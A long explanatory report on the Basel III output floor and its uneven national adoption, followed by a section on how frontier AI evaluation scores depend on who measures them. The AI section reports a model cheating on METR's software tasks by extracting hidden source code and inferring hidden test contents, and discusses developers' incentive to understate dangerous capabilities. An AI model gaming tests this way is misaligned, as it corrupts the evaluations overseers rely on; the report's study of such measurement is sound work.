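Banks with safe loans have the most obvious complaint. If a bank's mortgages deserve a risk weight of 10% and the standardised weight is 30%, a floor applied to them gives almost 22%, more than twice what their risk justifies. The European Banking Federation, an industry association, wants the EU to make the floor more sensitive to risk. It also supports lowering the percentage, but less strongly. Arnal and Lannoo say that much of the industry's complaint is more about losing a margin that some banks had come to rely on than about the ability to lend. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate.

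Defenders can also reply that a bank often cannot prove that its loans are so safe, because too few of its borrowers default. This reply is convincing for loans to governments and large companies but weaker for mortgages, where banks have data on far more defaults. The Committee reduced the problem by giving the standardised approach more detailed weights, particularly for loans secured on property. A safe bank may still have to hold more capital than it needs, because the floor does not adjust for its lower risk.

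A floor can also encourage a bank to take more risk within a standardised category. Suppose the rulebook gives all company loans a weight of 100%, while a bank's model gives 30% for its safest borrowers and 150% for weak ones. If the bank holds safe loans worth 100, its modelled RWA is 30, but the floor raises this to 72.5. The bank could replace about 35 of that 100 with weak loans, which pay more interest, before its modelled RWA reached 72.5 and its requirement began to rise.

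The higher-of rule limits this behaviour, because the model's figure applies again once it is the larger one. With a leverage ratio alone, the bank could replace all 100 loans without changing its capital requirement. This is a good reason to keep models alongside a floor, but a bank can still add a lot of risk before its requirement rises, and the safest banks can add the most.

Kiema and Jokivuolle (2011), in *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability*, model the effects of a 3% leverage ratio requirement. They find that it barely changes the total amount of safe and risky lending, because banks that had specialised in safe loans add risky ones. The requirement might even make banks less stable if they have badly misjudged the loans they consider safe, as they did before the subprime mortgage crisis.

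That result raises the worry that common limits make banks more alike. Banks that once specialised end up with similar mixtures of loans, and every bank affected by the floor has the same reason to prefer assets with low rulebook weights relative to their returns. If the rulebook weight for one asset is too low for its risk, many banks could lose money on it at once. The Basel Committee had warned after its trading tests that uniform models could cause instability.

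The floor replaces only the capital requirement, though, and banks may still use different models to price loans and set their own limits. Most banks would also remain above the floor. For both reasons, the floor is unlikely to push banks strongly towards uniformity, but there is little direct evidence either way, because no country applied the full floor in the years the main studies cover.

Money and Banking objects that the floor makes already complicated rules more complex, and would prefer to require more capital. It cites Sweden, whose supervisor required the four largest banks to hold common equity of between 19.2% and 23.9% of RWA. Higher requirements would make banks safer but would not make their ratios comparable. If two banks report RWA of 50 and 100 for the same loans, doubling the requirement from 8% to 16% raises their required capital from 4 and 8 to 8 and 16, so the first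 still needs half as much as the second.

They also suggest testing banks regularly on hypothetical portfolios and examining the models of those whose results are consistently low, as European supervisors already do. This preserves more of the information in banks' models than a floor does, but supervisors need the staff and the will to follow up, and the European Central Bank's review showed that following up takes a lot of work.

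### Supervisors' own incentives

Most of this debate assumes that supervisors want accurate models, but Colliard (2019) considers a national supervisor whose preferred capital requirements differ from those of the international body that wrote the rules. Such a supervisor may choose to tolerate biased models, which lets it give its banks lower requirements than that body intended while appearing to apply the rules in full.

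Evidence from the euro area suggests that it matters whether supervision is national or supranational. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studied the transfer of the largest banks from national supervisors to the European Central Bank. Banks under the central supervisor had to hold more capital for loans to the same firm than banks under local supervisors. The local supervisors had treated larger banks more favourably. But the banks' models also became less informative under central supervision. Leitner and Yilmaz's theory would predict this, although greater standardisation could also have caused it.

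The output floor limits how far a lenient supervisor can lower its banks' RWA by approving optimistic models. A bank's RWA cannot fall below 72.5% of the standardised figure, and outsiders can check this more easily than they can check a model. The limit holds only if the country has written the full floor into its own law.

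## How countries have adopted the output floor

The Basel Committee cannot make its members adopt the floor, and they have moved at very different speeds. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Committee's oversight body postponed the start of the final Basel III rules to 1 January 2023 and the full floor to 1 January 2028. That timetable would put the floor at 65% in 2026. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025), a summary of a finance conference, quotes an official who cited Committee data showing that only eight of 20 jurisdictions had fully implemented the rules.

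The table shows the status of the output floor in six jurisdictions, according to the European Commission staff document *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (July 2026). The last two columns apply each floor to the bank in the Basel Committee's example, which has RWA of 76 under its approved approaches and 140 under the standardised ones. They assume that the bank has capital of 10 and that the standardised rules are identical everywhere.

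| Jurisdiction | Floor in 2026 | Date for 72.5% | Example bank's RWA | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5% | Already in force | 101.5 | 9.9% |
| Canada | 67.5% | None | 94.5 | 10.6% |
| Japan | 60% | 31 March 2029 | 84 | 11.9% |
| EU | 55% | 1 January 2030 | 77 | 13.0% |
| UK | Not started | January 2030 | 76 | 13.2% |
| US | None | None | | |

The same bank would therefore report a ratio about three percentage points higher in the EU than in Australia. Most of this gap should close by 2030 if the EU, Japan and the UK keep to their plans.

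Canada has frozen its floor at 67.5% without setting a date for raising it to the full level. For the example bank, Canada's floor already produces nearly three-quarters of the increase in RWA that the full floor would. But a freeze is harder for other countries to deal with than a delay, because they cannot tell whether Canada will ever finish.

The EU's floor began at 50% in 2025 and rises by five percentage points each January to 70% in 2029, then to 72.5% in 2030. At 50% it does not affect the example bank, and at 55% it adds only 1 to the bank's RWA. Readers can therefore learn little from the first two years about how EU banks will respond to the full floor.

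In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority published its final rules in January 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules for internal models of market risk follow on 1 January 2028. A central bank official said at the Eurofi conference that these models mostly concern international business, so it was prudent to wait and see what the United States would do.

### Lower weights inside the EU's floor

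The floor is a percentage of a standardised figure, so a country can weaken it by lowering that figure and leaving the percentage unchanged. EU law does this for some loans. Loans to companies without a credit rating normally have a standardised risk weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may use 65% if it estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%.

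Suppose a bank has lent 100 to unrated companies with a PD of 0.25% and has no other assets. Its model gives these loans a risk weight of 49%. The table shows the bank's RWA under the full floor.

| | Weight of 100% | Temporary weight of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised RWA | 100 | 65 |
| 72.5% of standardised | 72.5 | 47.1 |
| Modelled RWA | 49 | 49 |
| RWA the bank must use | 72.5 | 49 |

With the lower weight, the floor does not affect this bank. For such loans, the EU's floor will be about 47% of the normal standardised figure even in 2030, below the 50% at which the EU began in 2025.

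The condition also makes the floor depend on the bank's own estimate, which the Basel Committee had tried to prevent by barring the IRB approach from the standardised calculation. Under the EU's rule, a loan of 100 adds 72.5 to the floor if the bank estimates a PD of 0.6%, and 47.1 if it estimates 0.5%. A bank whose requirement depends on the floor has a strong reason to estimate PDs just below the threshold for borderline companies. Supervisors can look for clusters of estimates there, but they would have to inspect the models to tell whether the estimates were wrong.

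Member states may also allow lower weights for certain home mortgages, subject to conditions, and the law includes temporary measures for derivatives and securitisations. Arnal and Lannoo note that the law allows extensions of up to four years after the EBA has evaluated each measure. Some of the relief could therefore last until the end of 2036, almost two decades after the Basel agreement.

### Subsidiaries in the EU

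The EU is stricter than the Basel text in one respect. The Committee designed the floor for a banking group as a whole, but the EU also applies it to individual banks within the group. The next table shows the effect on an invented group with two subsidiaries.

| | Modelled RWA | Standardised RWA | RWA after the full floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary X | 50 | 100 | 72.5 |
| Subsidiary Y | 90 | 100 | 90 |
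| Sum of the two | 140 | 200 | 162.5 |
| Group as a whole | 140 | 200 | 145 |

At group level, Subsidiary Y's high figure makes up for most of Subsidiary X's low one. If each must meet the floor separately, the group has to keep more capital in Subsidiary X, even though Subsidiary Y is well above its own floor.

In 2021, the European Commission proposed applying the floor only at group level. In the negotiations that followed, countries that host subsidiaries of foreign banks wanted it to apply to individual banks too. They wanted local banks to hold enough capital, and they feared that a parent in trouble would take capital out of its subsidiaries and leave local depositors and taxpayers with the losses. This fear is reasonable because the EU has no common deposit insurance. A member state may exempt a subsidiary from the floor if its parent is in the same country and applies the floor to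 the whole group, but there is no general exemption for subsidiaries whose parent is in another country.

### The Commission's review

Under EU law, the Commission was due to assess the competitiveness of the banking sector in 2028. After pressure from banks, it brought the assessment forward and held a consultation from February to April 2026. The Commission asked whether to extend the temporary relief or make it permanent, whether to apply the floor only to groups, and whether to raise, lower or otherwise change the 72.5% level.

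The European Banking Federation wanted a lower and more risk-sensitive floor, applied only at group level, and longer relief. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks in wholesale markets, wanted the EU to make the relief for unrated companies, low-risk mortgages and derivatives a permanent part of the standardised approach. That would affect more than the floor, because banks without internal models use the standardised approach for their ordinary capital requirements.

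The leaders of the European Central Bank's supervisory arm warned governments against cutting capital requirements to improve competitiveness. The euro area's central banks told the European Commission that there was no evidence that capital requirements had limited banks' capacity to lend.

Arnal and Lannoo side with the supervisors. They argue that making the relief permanent, without evidence that the Basel weights are wrong, would in effect lower the floor. They would rather address cases where a supervisor makes a bank hold capital twice for the same weakness, once through the floor and again through an individual add-on. They also support simpler reporting and fewer national barriers inside the EU. Their suggestion about add-ons is sensible, but it requires supervisors to explain what each add-on is for, which they have often been reluctant to do.

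In a Communication with the same title as the July staff document, the European Commission promised "clear proposals" for changing the floor and the relief for unrated companies and mortgages, but it has not yet said what the changes will be. It will also assess whether banks should need an external rating to give a company a lower risk weight. It concedes that dropping this condition might discourage companies from getting rated, which would leave banks and investors with less information.

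In September the commissioner for financial services, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said that a legislative package would follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to ECO's *Bruxelas prepara “pacote legislativo abrangente” para reforçar banca europeia* (2026). Valdis Dombrovskis, another senior commissioner, promised not to "lower the bar" but wanted standards that suited Europe's circumstances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU finance ministers eye banking overhaul as €11.2b costs expose inefficiencies*. Walker's (2026) Risk.net analysis, *Rewriting the output floor*, found that, of the reforms under discussion, permanent relief would cut requirements the most by 2033. Changes to the treatment of market risk would help some banks and hurt others. The option with the largest effect would therefore leave the 72.5% figure unchanged, so outsiders would be least likely to notice it.

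### The US proposal to drop most models

In 2023, US regulators proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%. Banks fought the plan and won support in Congress from Republicans and dozens of Democrats. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies withdrew the plan and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, these would lower large banks' requirements by about 4.8%.

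The new rules would apply mainly to the largest and most internationally active US banks. These banks could no longer use internal models for credit and operational risk and would calculate both with weights and formulas set by the regulators. They could still use models for market risk. The proposal contains no general floor of 72.5%.

For the bank in the Basel Committee's example, removing the floor would lower RWA from 101.5 to 76, while removing the models would raise it to 140. The Basel rules allow a system without models. In such a system, a floor has little effect because there is no modelled figure for it to raise, and two banks with the same loans would report the same credit RWA, which the floor alone does not achieve.

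The comparison depends on the US risk weights. The Commission's staff count more than 20 points on which the proposal is more lenient than the Basel text. The example bank would end up below 101.5 only if US standardised figures were on average more than 27.5% lower than Basel's. Arnal and Lannoo expect US banks' RWA to generally stay above the level that the floor would require. The Collins Amendment of 2010 also stops large US banks from using models to go below the capital that the generally applicable rules require.

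Dropping models means giving up the risk sensitivity and the better data on defaults that the Basel Committee hoped to gain by allowing them.

Market risk is more worrying because in some cases a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use the standardised figure when it is lower than the modelled one. The table compares this with the Basel floor for a hypothetical bank with only trading positions.

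| Modelled RWA | Standardised RWA | With the Basel floor | With the standardised figure as a cap and no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The Basel floor raises low model results, whereas the cap lowers high ones, so under the cap even honest errors would reduce capital overall. If two banks' models give 80 and 120 for the same positions, a cap of 100 lowers the average from 100 to 90. Arnal and Lannoo expect limited effects on a diversified group but a material advantage for a bank that concentrates on trading. They add that banks with less than $5 billion of trading activity would be exempt from the complex market-risk rules, while the corresponding EU threshold is €50 million.

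The headline cut of 4.8% is weak evidence about any of this, because a substantial share of the savings in such estimates comes from changes to the surcharge on the most systemically important banks and to buffers based on stress tests. US and EU banks also started from different requirements. The European Central Bank estimated that the largest EU banks would face stricter requirements under the existing US rules than under the EU's new ones, mainly because of the higher US surcharge and legal limits on models. It published few details of its method, so the estimate is better evidence of the direction of the gap than of its size.

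On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the rules that month, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, a Reuters report. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that bankers and lawyers expected few large changes to the text. Banks were still objecting to one standardised rule, which would count 10% of a credit line's unused amount as an exposure even if the bank could cancel the line at any time. Banks currently hold no capital against such lines. Regulators reply that a bank might not cancel them in a crisis.

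The rules may not last. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 plan and remains on the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the March proposal. The two other board members appointed by Democratic presidents supported it but reserved judgement on the final version. Bank executives told Asharq Al-Awsat that they wanted Democratic votes because a later administration would find it harder to reverse a bipartisan rule. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has also sued, accusing Bowman of meeting bank chiefs in secret to shape the rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules are still pending, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*.

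The March proposal also set no compliance date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, warned that without a date, risk teams would struggle to get resources for the work.

### How the Basel Committee grades national rules

The Committee exerts pressure mainly through publicity. Under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which also produced the 2013 studies of RWA, teams from other members compare a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text. The Committee then publishes a grade for each part of the rules and one for the whole, ranging from compliant through largely compliant and materially non-compliant to non-compliant. The assessors consider how much each departure affects banks' capital ratios, so a trivial difference in wording does not necessarily lower the grade.

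In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU materially non-compliant overall. The EU's lowest grade, non-compliant, was for counterparty credit risk. It had exempted derivatives with many non-financial companies, pension funds and governments from a charge that covers losses when the other party's credit quality deteriorates. The exemption made hedging cheaper for those customers, and both they and the banks liked it. The EU kept it despite the poor grade when it later adopted the final Basel III rules.

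Investors and other governments can still use the grades to see where a country has departed from the agreement. For the floor, a grade is more useful than the percentage alone because an assessor can look at the risk weights to which the percentage is applied. A 72.5% floor may be quite a different limit in the EU than in Australia if loans to unrated companies have a risk weight of 65% in one and 100% in the other.

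### The floor's effect on banks

Estimates of how many banks the floor will affect differ considerably, mostly because they are based on different measures. The Commission's staff argue that risk-based requirements would become secondary for most banks, citing the EBA's 2024 monitoring report, in which either the floor or the leverage ratio would determine the requirement for nearly 80% of EU banks once the rules applied in full. But that figure combines two rules, and weakening the floor would not lower the requirement for a bank whose requirement is set by the leverage ratio.

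According to the same document, research by the European Central Bank's supervisors suggests that the floor may determine RWA at about 20 of the banks they supervise directly. That is roughly 18% of the 111 such banks, not far from the 24% that the Basel Committee's monitoring data suggest for 2028 in an international sample.

The effect varies widely between banks. An industry speaker at the Eurofi conference put the average increase in risk-weighted assets from the EU's new rules at about 5% under the transitional arrangements, with rises of 10% to 12% at the most affected banks and falls of up to 15% at others, especially mortgage lenders. One bank reported an increase of 40% under the final rules. These figures cover the whole package, including the new standardised weights, and a speaker's summary is a weaker source than a monitoring report.

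Hungary's central bank, by contrast, does not expect the floor to affect the country's banks with IRB models, because it already prevents them from using models that underestimate risk and sets additional requirements for individual banks. If that is right, strict supervision can make the floor unnecessary within one country, though foreign investors would have to trust the supervisor's assessment.

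### National adjustment and the common limit

The best argument for national adjustment is that the same risk weights can affect banks differently in different economies. US banks move many of their mortgages off their balance sheets by passing them to government-sponsored enterprises. European banks tend to keep theirs, along with many loans to companies that have no credit rating. A floor built on standardised weights therefore affects European banks more, even if their models are no more optimistic. European companies also depend more on bank loans, so a mistake in the weights would do more damage there.

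Legal differences also affect risk. Speakers at the Eurofi conference noted that a bank's promise to lend is binding in some countries but not in others, which changes how much risk an unused credit line carries. Home buyers can commonly borrow the full value of a house in some EU countries but must put down 20% to 30% in others.

These arguments support better weights more than a lower percentage. A single weight of 100% for every unrated company is crude, and a country with thousands of sound unrated companies has good reason to refine it. Lowering the floor from 72.5% to, say, 65% would help every bank with low modelled figures, including those whose models are wrong. Critics quoted by the Commission's staff go further and claim that the Basel Committee calibrated the standardised weights on US data alone. The staff do not test this claim, and it would need testing before it could justify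 changing the weights.

Arnal and Lannoo reply that if the EU weakens the floor because the United States has chosen another design, it will have little standing to complain when other countries depart from the agreement. The EU was among those that pushed hardest for a credible limit on models in 2017, and it has spent years urging other countries to apply the agreement faithfully.

One country's delay in applying the market-risk rules has become a reason for others to delay. The EU postponed the rules twice, to 1 January 2027, citing delays in the United States and the UK. The UK delayed the part covering banks' internal models, partly to see what the United States would do. In June 2026 the Commission adopted a further measure to soften the rules' effect until the end of 2029, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and national governments. Each decision was defensible, because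 trading business can move quickly between financial centres.

Delaying the floor does less lasting harm than making an exception to it, provided the final date holds. The EU's two extra years will stop mattering in 2030, but the lower risk weights for unrated companies will continue, and banks that have planned around them will press to keep them. The exception also does more to hinder comparison between countries, because an investor who sees a 72.5% floor in both has no obvious reason to check whether it is calculated from the same base. Requiring banks to publish their RWA with and without national relief would remove much of that problem, even where governments cannot agree to end the relief.

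## How far measurements of frontier AI risk depend on who measures

The Basel Committee decides what banks must measure, writes the formula and sets the minimum ratio, and still gets different results from different banks. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of RWA. Developers and outside evaluators measure several things that people often run together:

- A capability score is a model's result on a test, such as the share of maths problems it solves.
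- A threshold judgement is a decision about whether a model can do something dangerous enough to need extra precautions, such as carrying out AI research without human help.
- A risk estimate is the probability that a model, or AI in general, causes a catastrophe.

A capability score is one piece of evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that judgement is one piece of evidence for a risk estimate. A model can score highly but pose little risk if its safeguards work or few people can use it. Most of the evidence on whether results depend on who measures is about capability scores.

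### Who sets the thresholds and runs the tests

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. In the EU, a developer can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The table shows how the 2025 versions of these documents divide the work. The companies revise their frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

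| Document | Who sets the thresholds | Who tests | Who decides that the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI | OpenAI, sometimes with outside evaluators | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, sometimes with outside evaluators | The company's own governance bodies |
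| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Anthropic | Anthropic, sometimes with outside evaluators | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code (July 2025) | The developer, which must justify them | The developer, plus independent evaluators unless an exception applies | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |

A developer therefore has more freedom than a bank using the IRB approach. The bank can lower its estimates but cannot change the 8% minimum, while a developer under its own framework can change both the test and the limit.

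The EU Code constrains developers more than the company frameworks do. It requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result also holds in real use) and reproducibility, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Two tests can meet these standards and still give different scores. The Code also requires independent evaluators, but it allows exceptions, for example when a developer has looked for qualified ones and found none.

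Developers tend to see outside testing as an addition to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes it as a complement to internal safety work and says the right mix of the two depends partly on how close a model is to a threshold and how much in-house expertise the developer has.

### One model with three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task if the model completes 50% of tasks that long. In June 2026, it reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to work out the contents of a hidden test set.

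The time horizon depends heavily on how an evaluator scores these attempts. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows its success rate under three scoring rules, next to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
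|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the example, the model's time horizon is below eight hours under the first rule, exactly eight under the second and above eight under the third. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives the widest interval because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. The upper end of that interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

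METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a company that wants to know which tasks it can safely delegate. Whether to do so is less clear for someone worried about danger, because a model that can break into a hidden test suite has shown a skill that matters for security, even if the task was meant to test a different one. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

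All three come from one organisation and one set of data, so they show how much the result depends on method even when the measurer stays the same. A second evaluator could add more variation. METR believes its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have had less cheating to score.

### One model with two harnesses

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. A harness is the program that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and manages which information carries over from one step to the next. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward.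 The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compress long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works on a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
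| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%. This 37.2-point gap slightly understates the effect of the harness, because the scores come from different effort levels. At high effort, the gap is 45 points. Effort hardly affects scores in the Provider Adapter but greatly affects them in the other harness, so an evaluator who tested only the Provider Adapter would conclude that the effort setting was unimportant.

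ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the other harness to show what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Both kinds of score are valid, but comparing one with the other is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison attributed the effect of the harness to the newer model. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

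OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. Two months earlier, the company had objected to Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning Sol in the company's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and compressed long histories. This may well have been a fairer test of what Sol could do, since customers can use the same features.

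A developer that wants to impress customers has a reason to find the settings that triple a score. A limit on dangerous capabilities would reverse that incentive if a high score meant delay or costly safeguards. The developer would then have little reason to look for those settings, and could leave them off without reporting anything false. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error went uncorrected for much the same reason, because it produced a figure that suited the traders. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, so its results show only how much the choice of settings could change a score.

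### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest equivalent to the Basel Committee's hypothetical portfolio exercises is a series of joint tests by government AI institutes. The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has members from nine countries and the EU. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its members decided to concentrate on the science of measurement.

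For the first test, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each evaluated Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the results. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test. Some SQuAD2.0 questions can't be answered from the text, to see whether a model makes something up. The test's F1 score combines two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

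| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's first result implied that the model got 10.1% of problems wrong, nearly three times the US figure of 3.6%.

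The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to output parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. A correct solution can count as wrong if the limit cuts off the model's reasoning before the final answer, or if the program is written for a different answer format. Correcting these problems removed nearly all of the gap between Singapore and the US. The UK result stayed 1.6 points below the US one, more than the sum of the two institutes' stated margins of error.

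The wider spread on SQuAD2.0 came instead from the prompts, which the institutes deliberately varied to see how much they mattered, so there was no error to correct. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The UK and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, Llama would have needed them based on the US score but not on the UK or Singaporean score.

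None of the three institutes had built the model or stood to gain from a particular score, so the differences show that honest evaluators can disagree on an identical model. But they don't show how much the institutes would disagree about a dangerous capability, because the benchmarks were easy public ones that the network itself considered largely saturated, meaning that good models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Three institutes are also far fewer than the 17 banks in the second trading test.

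### Disagreement between graders

The second exercise, in 2025, mainly tested how well models' safeguards work in different languages, but it also compared graders. Singapore's institute sent harmful and harmless requests in ten languages to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). A third model graded the answers as acceptable or not, and people from the institutes graded them again.

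The model and human grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the largest differences in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The grading model accepted these answers because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test needed and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The grading model rated this answer acceptable, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

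The human grades are also imperfect. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same request again, and most languages had few reviewers.

Disagreement grew when the institutes tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a third exercise, which tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models graded the results and disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, averaged across languages, according to the British institute's summary (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*).

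How the disagreements affect a model's score depends on their direction. Suppose human graders pass 45 tasks out of 100 and a grading model disagrees on 24. If it is too lenient on all 24, it reports a pass rate of 69%. If it is too lenient on 12 and too strict on 12, it reports 45%, the same as the humans. In the exercise, the grading models were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A developer that used such a grader would usually report that its model is safer than human graders would find, even if it didn't choose the grader for that reason.

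Some of the disagreement was about what counts as safe behaviour. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, human graders failed it for partly complying, while some grading models passed it because it had not finished the task. The institutes also debated whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A clearer rule could settle each case, but someone would have to choose that rule.

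### Settings that made little difference

The third exercise also included cybersecurity tests, which are the best evidence that scores can be fairly stable. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks. They started from a common setup with ten attempts per puzzle, then changed one setting at a time.

Neither changing the prompt nor removing one of the model's tools had a significant effect. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could use produced almost no extra successes. The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39%, while the other's barely changed. The report's statistical analysis identifies Model E as the sensitive one, but its recommendations name Model F.

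These results seem to conflict with the 2024 pilot, in which small changes moved scores by several points, and with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. This may be partly because the two models were weak. Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts, and a model that does this gains nothing from more time. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model might have used the extra text to solve more puzzles. The confidence intervals were also wide, so moderate effects could have gone unnoticed.

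The institutes shared the work and varied the test settings, so the results do not show whether three institutes working separately would have got the same scores. The tests did reveal faults that separate teams might have handled differently. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of problems with the test environment appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. An evaluator that repaired or excluded puzzles with such faults would probably report higher scores than one that left them unchanged.

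### What evaluators agree on

The network published its first common guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. It recommends also keeping prompts and settings fixed to compare models under identical conditions, but adapting them to each model to find the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

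For dangerous capabilities, the second aim usually matters more, since a determined attacker will also look for the best prompt. But pursuing it makes the score depend on the evaluator's skill and effort. The US institute's SQuAD2.0 score was higher partly because it spent more time on prompts. Under the guidance, evaluators should record each change they make and its effect. This lets others see where a score came from, but the guidance does not specify when evaluators should stop trying to improve it.

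The guidance covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out most of what a threshold judgement needs, including agent tests, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will look at agents next. UK AISI also reports that members at an earlier meeting in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be.

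For most published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the result depended on who measured it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

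The second figure may not be typical, because people are more likely to repeat a test when a result is important or surprising. Some of the differences will also reflect settings that the organisations chose openly. But readers often cannot check, since 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, outside parties gave these details in 16.6% of cases and developers in none. Developers may have commercial or security reasons for leaving them out. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's institute, points out that evaluators disclose information differently because their positions and interests differ.

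### From scores to threshold judgements

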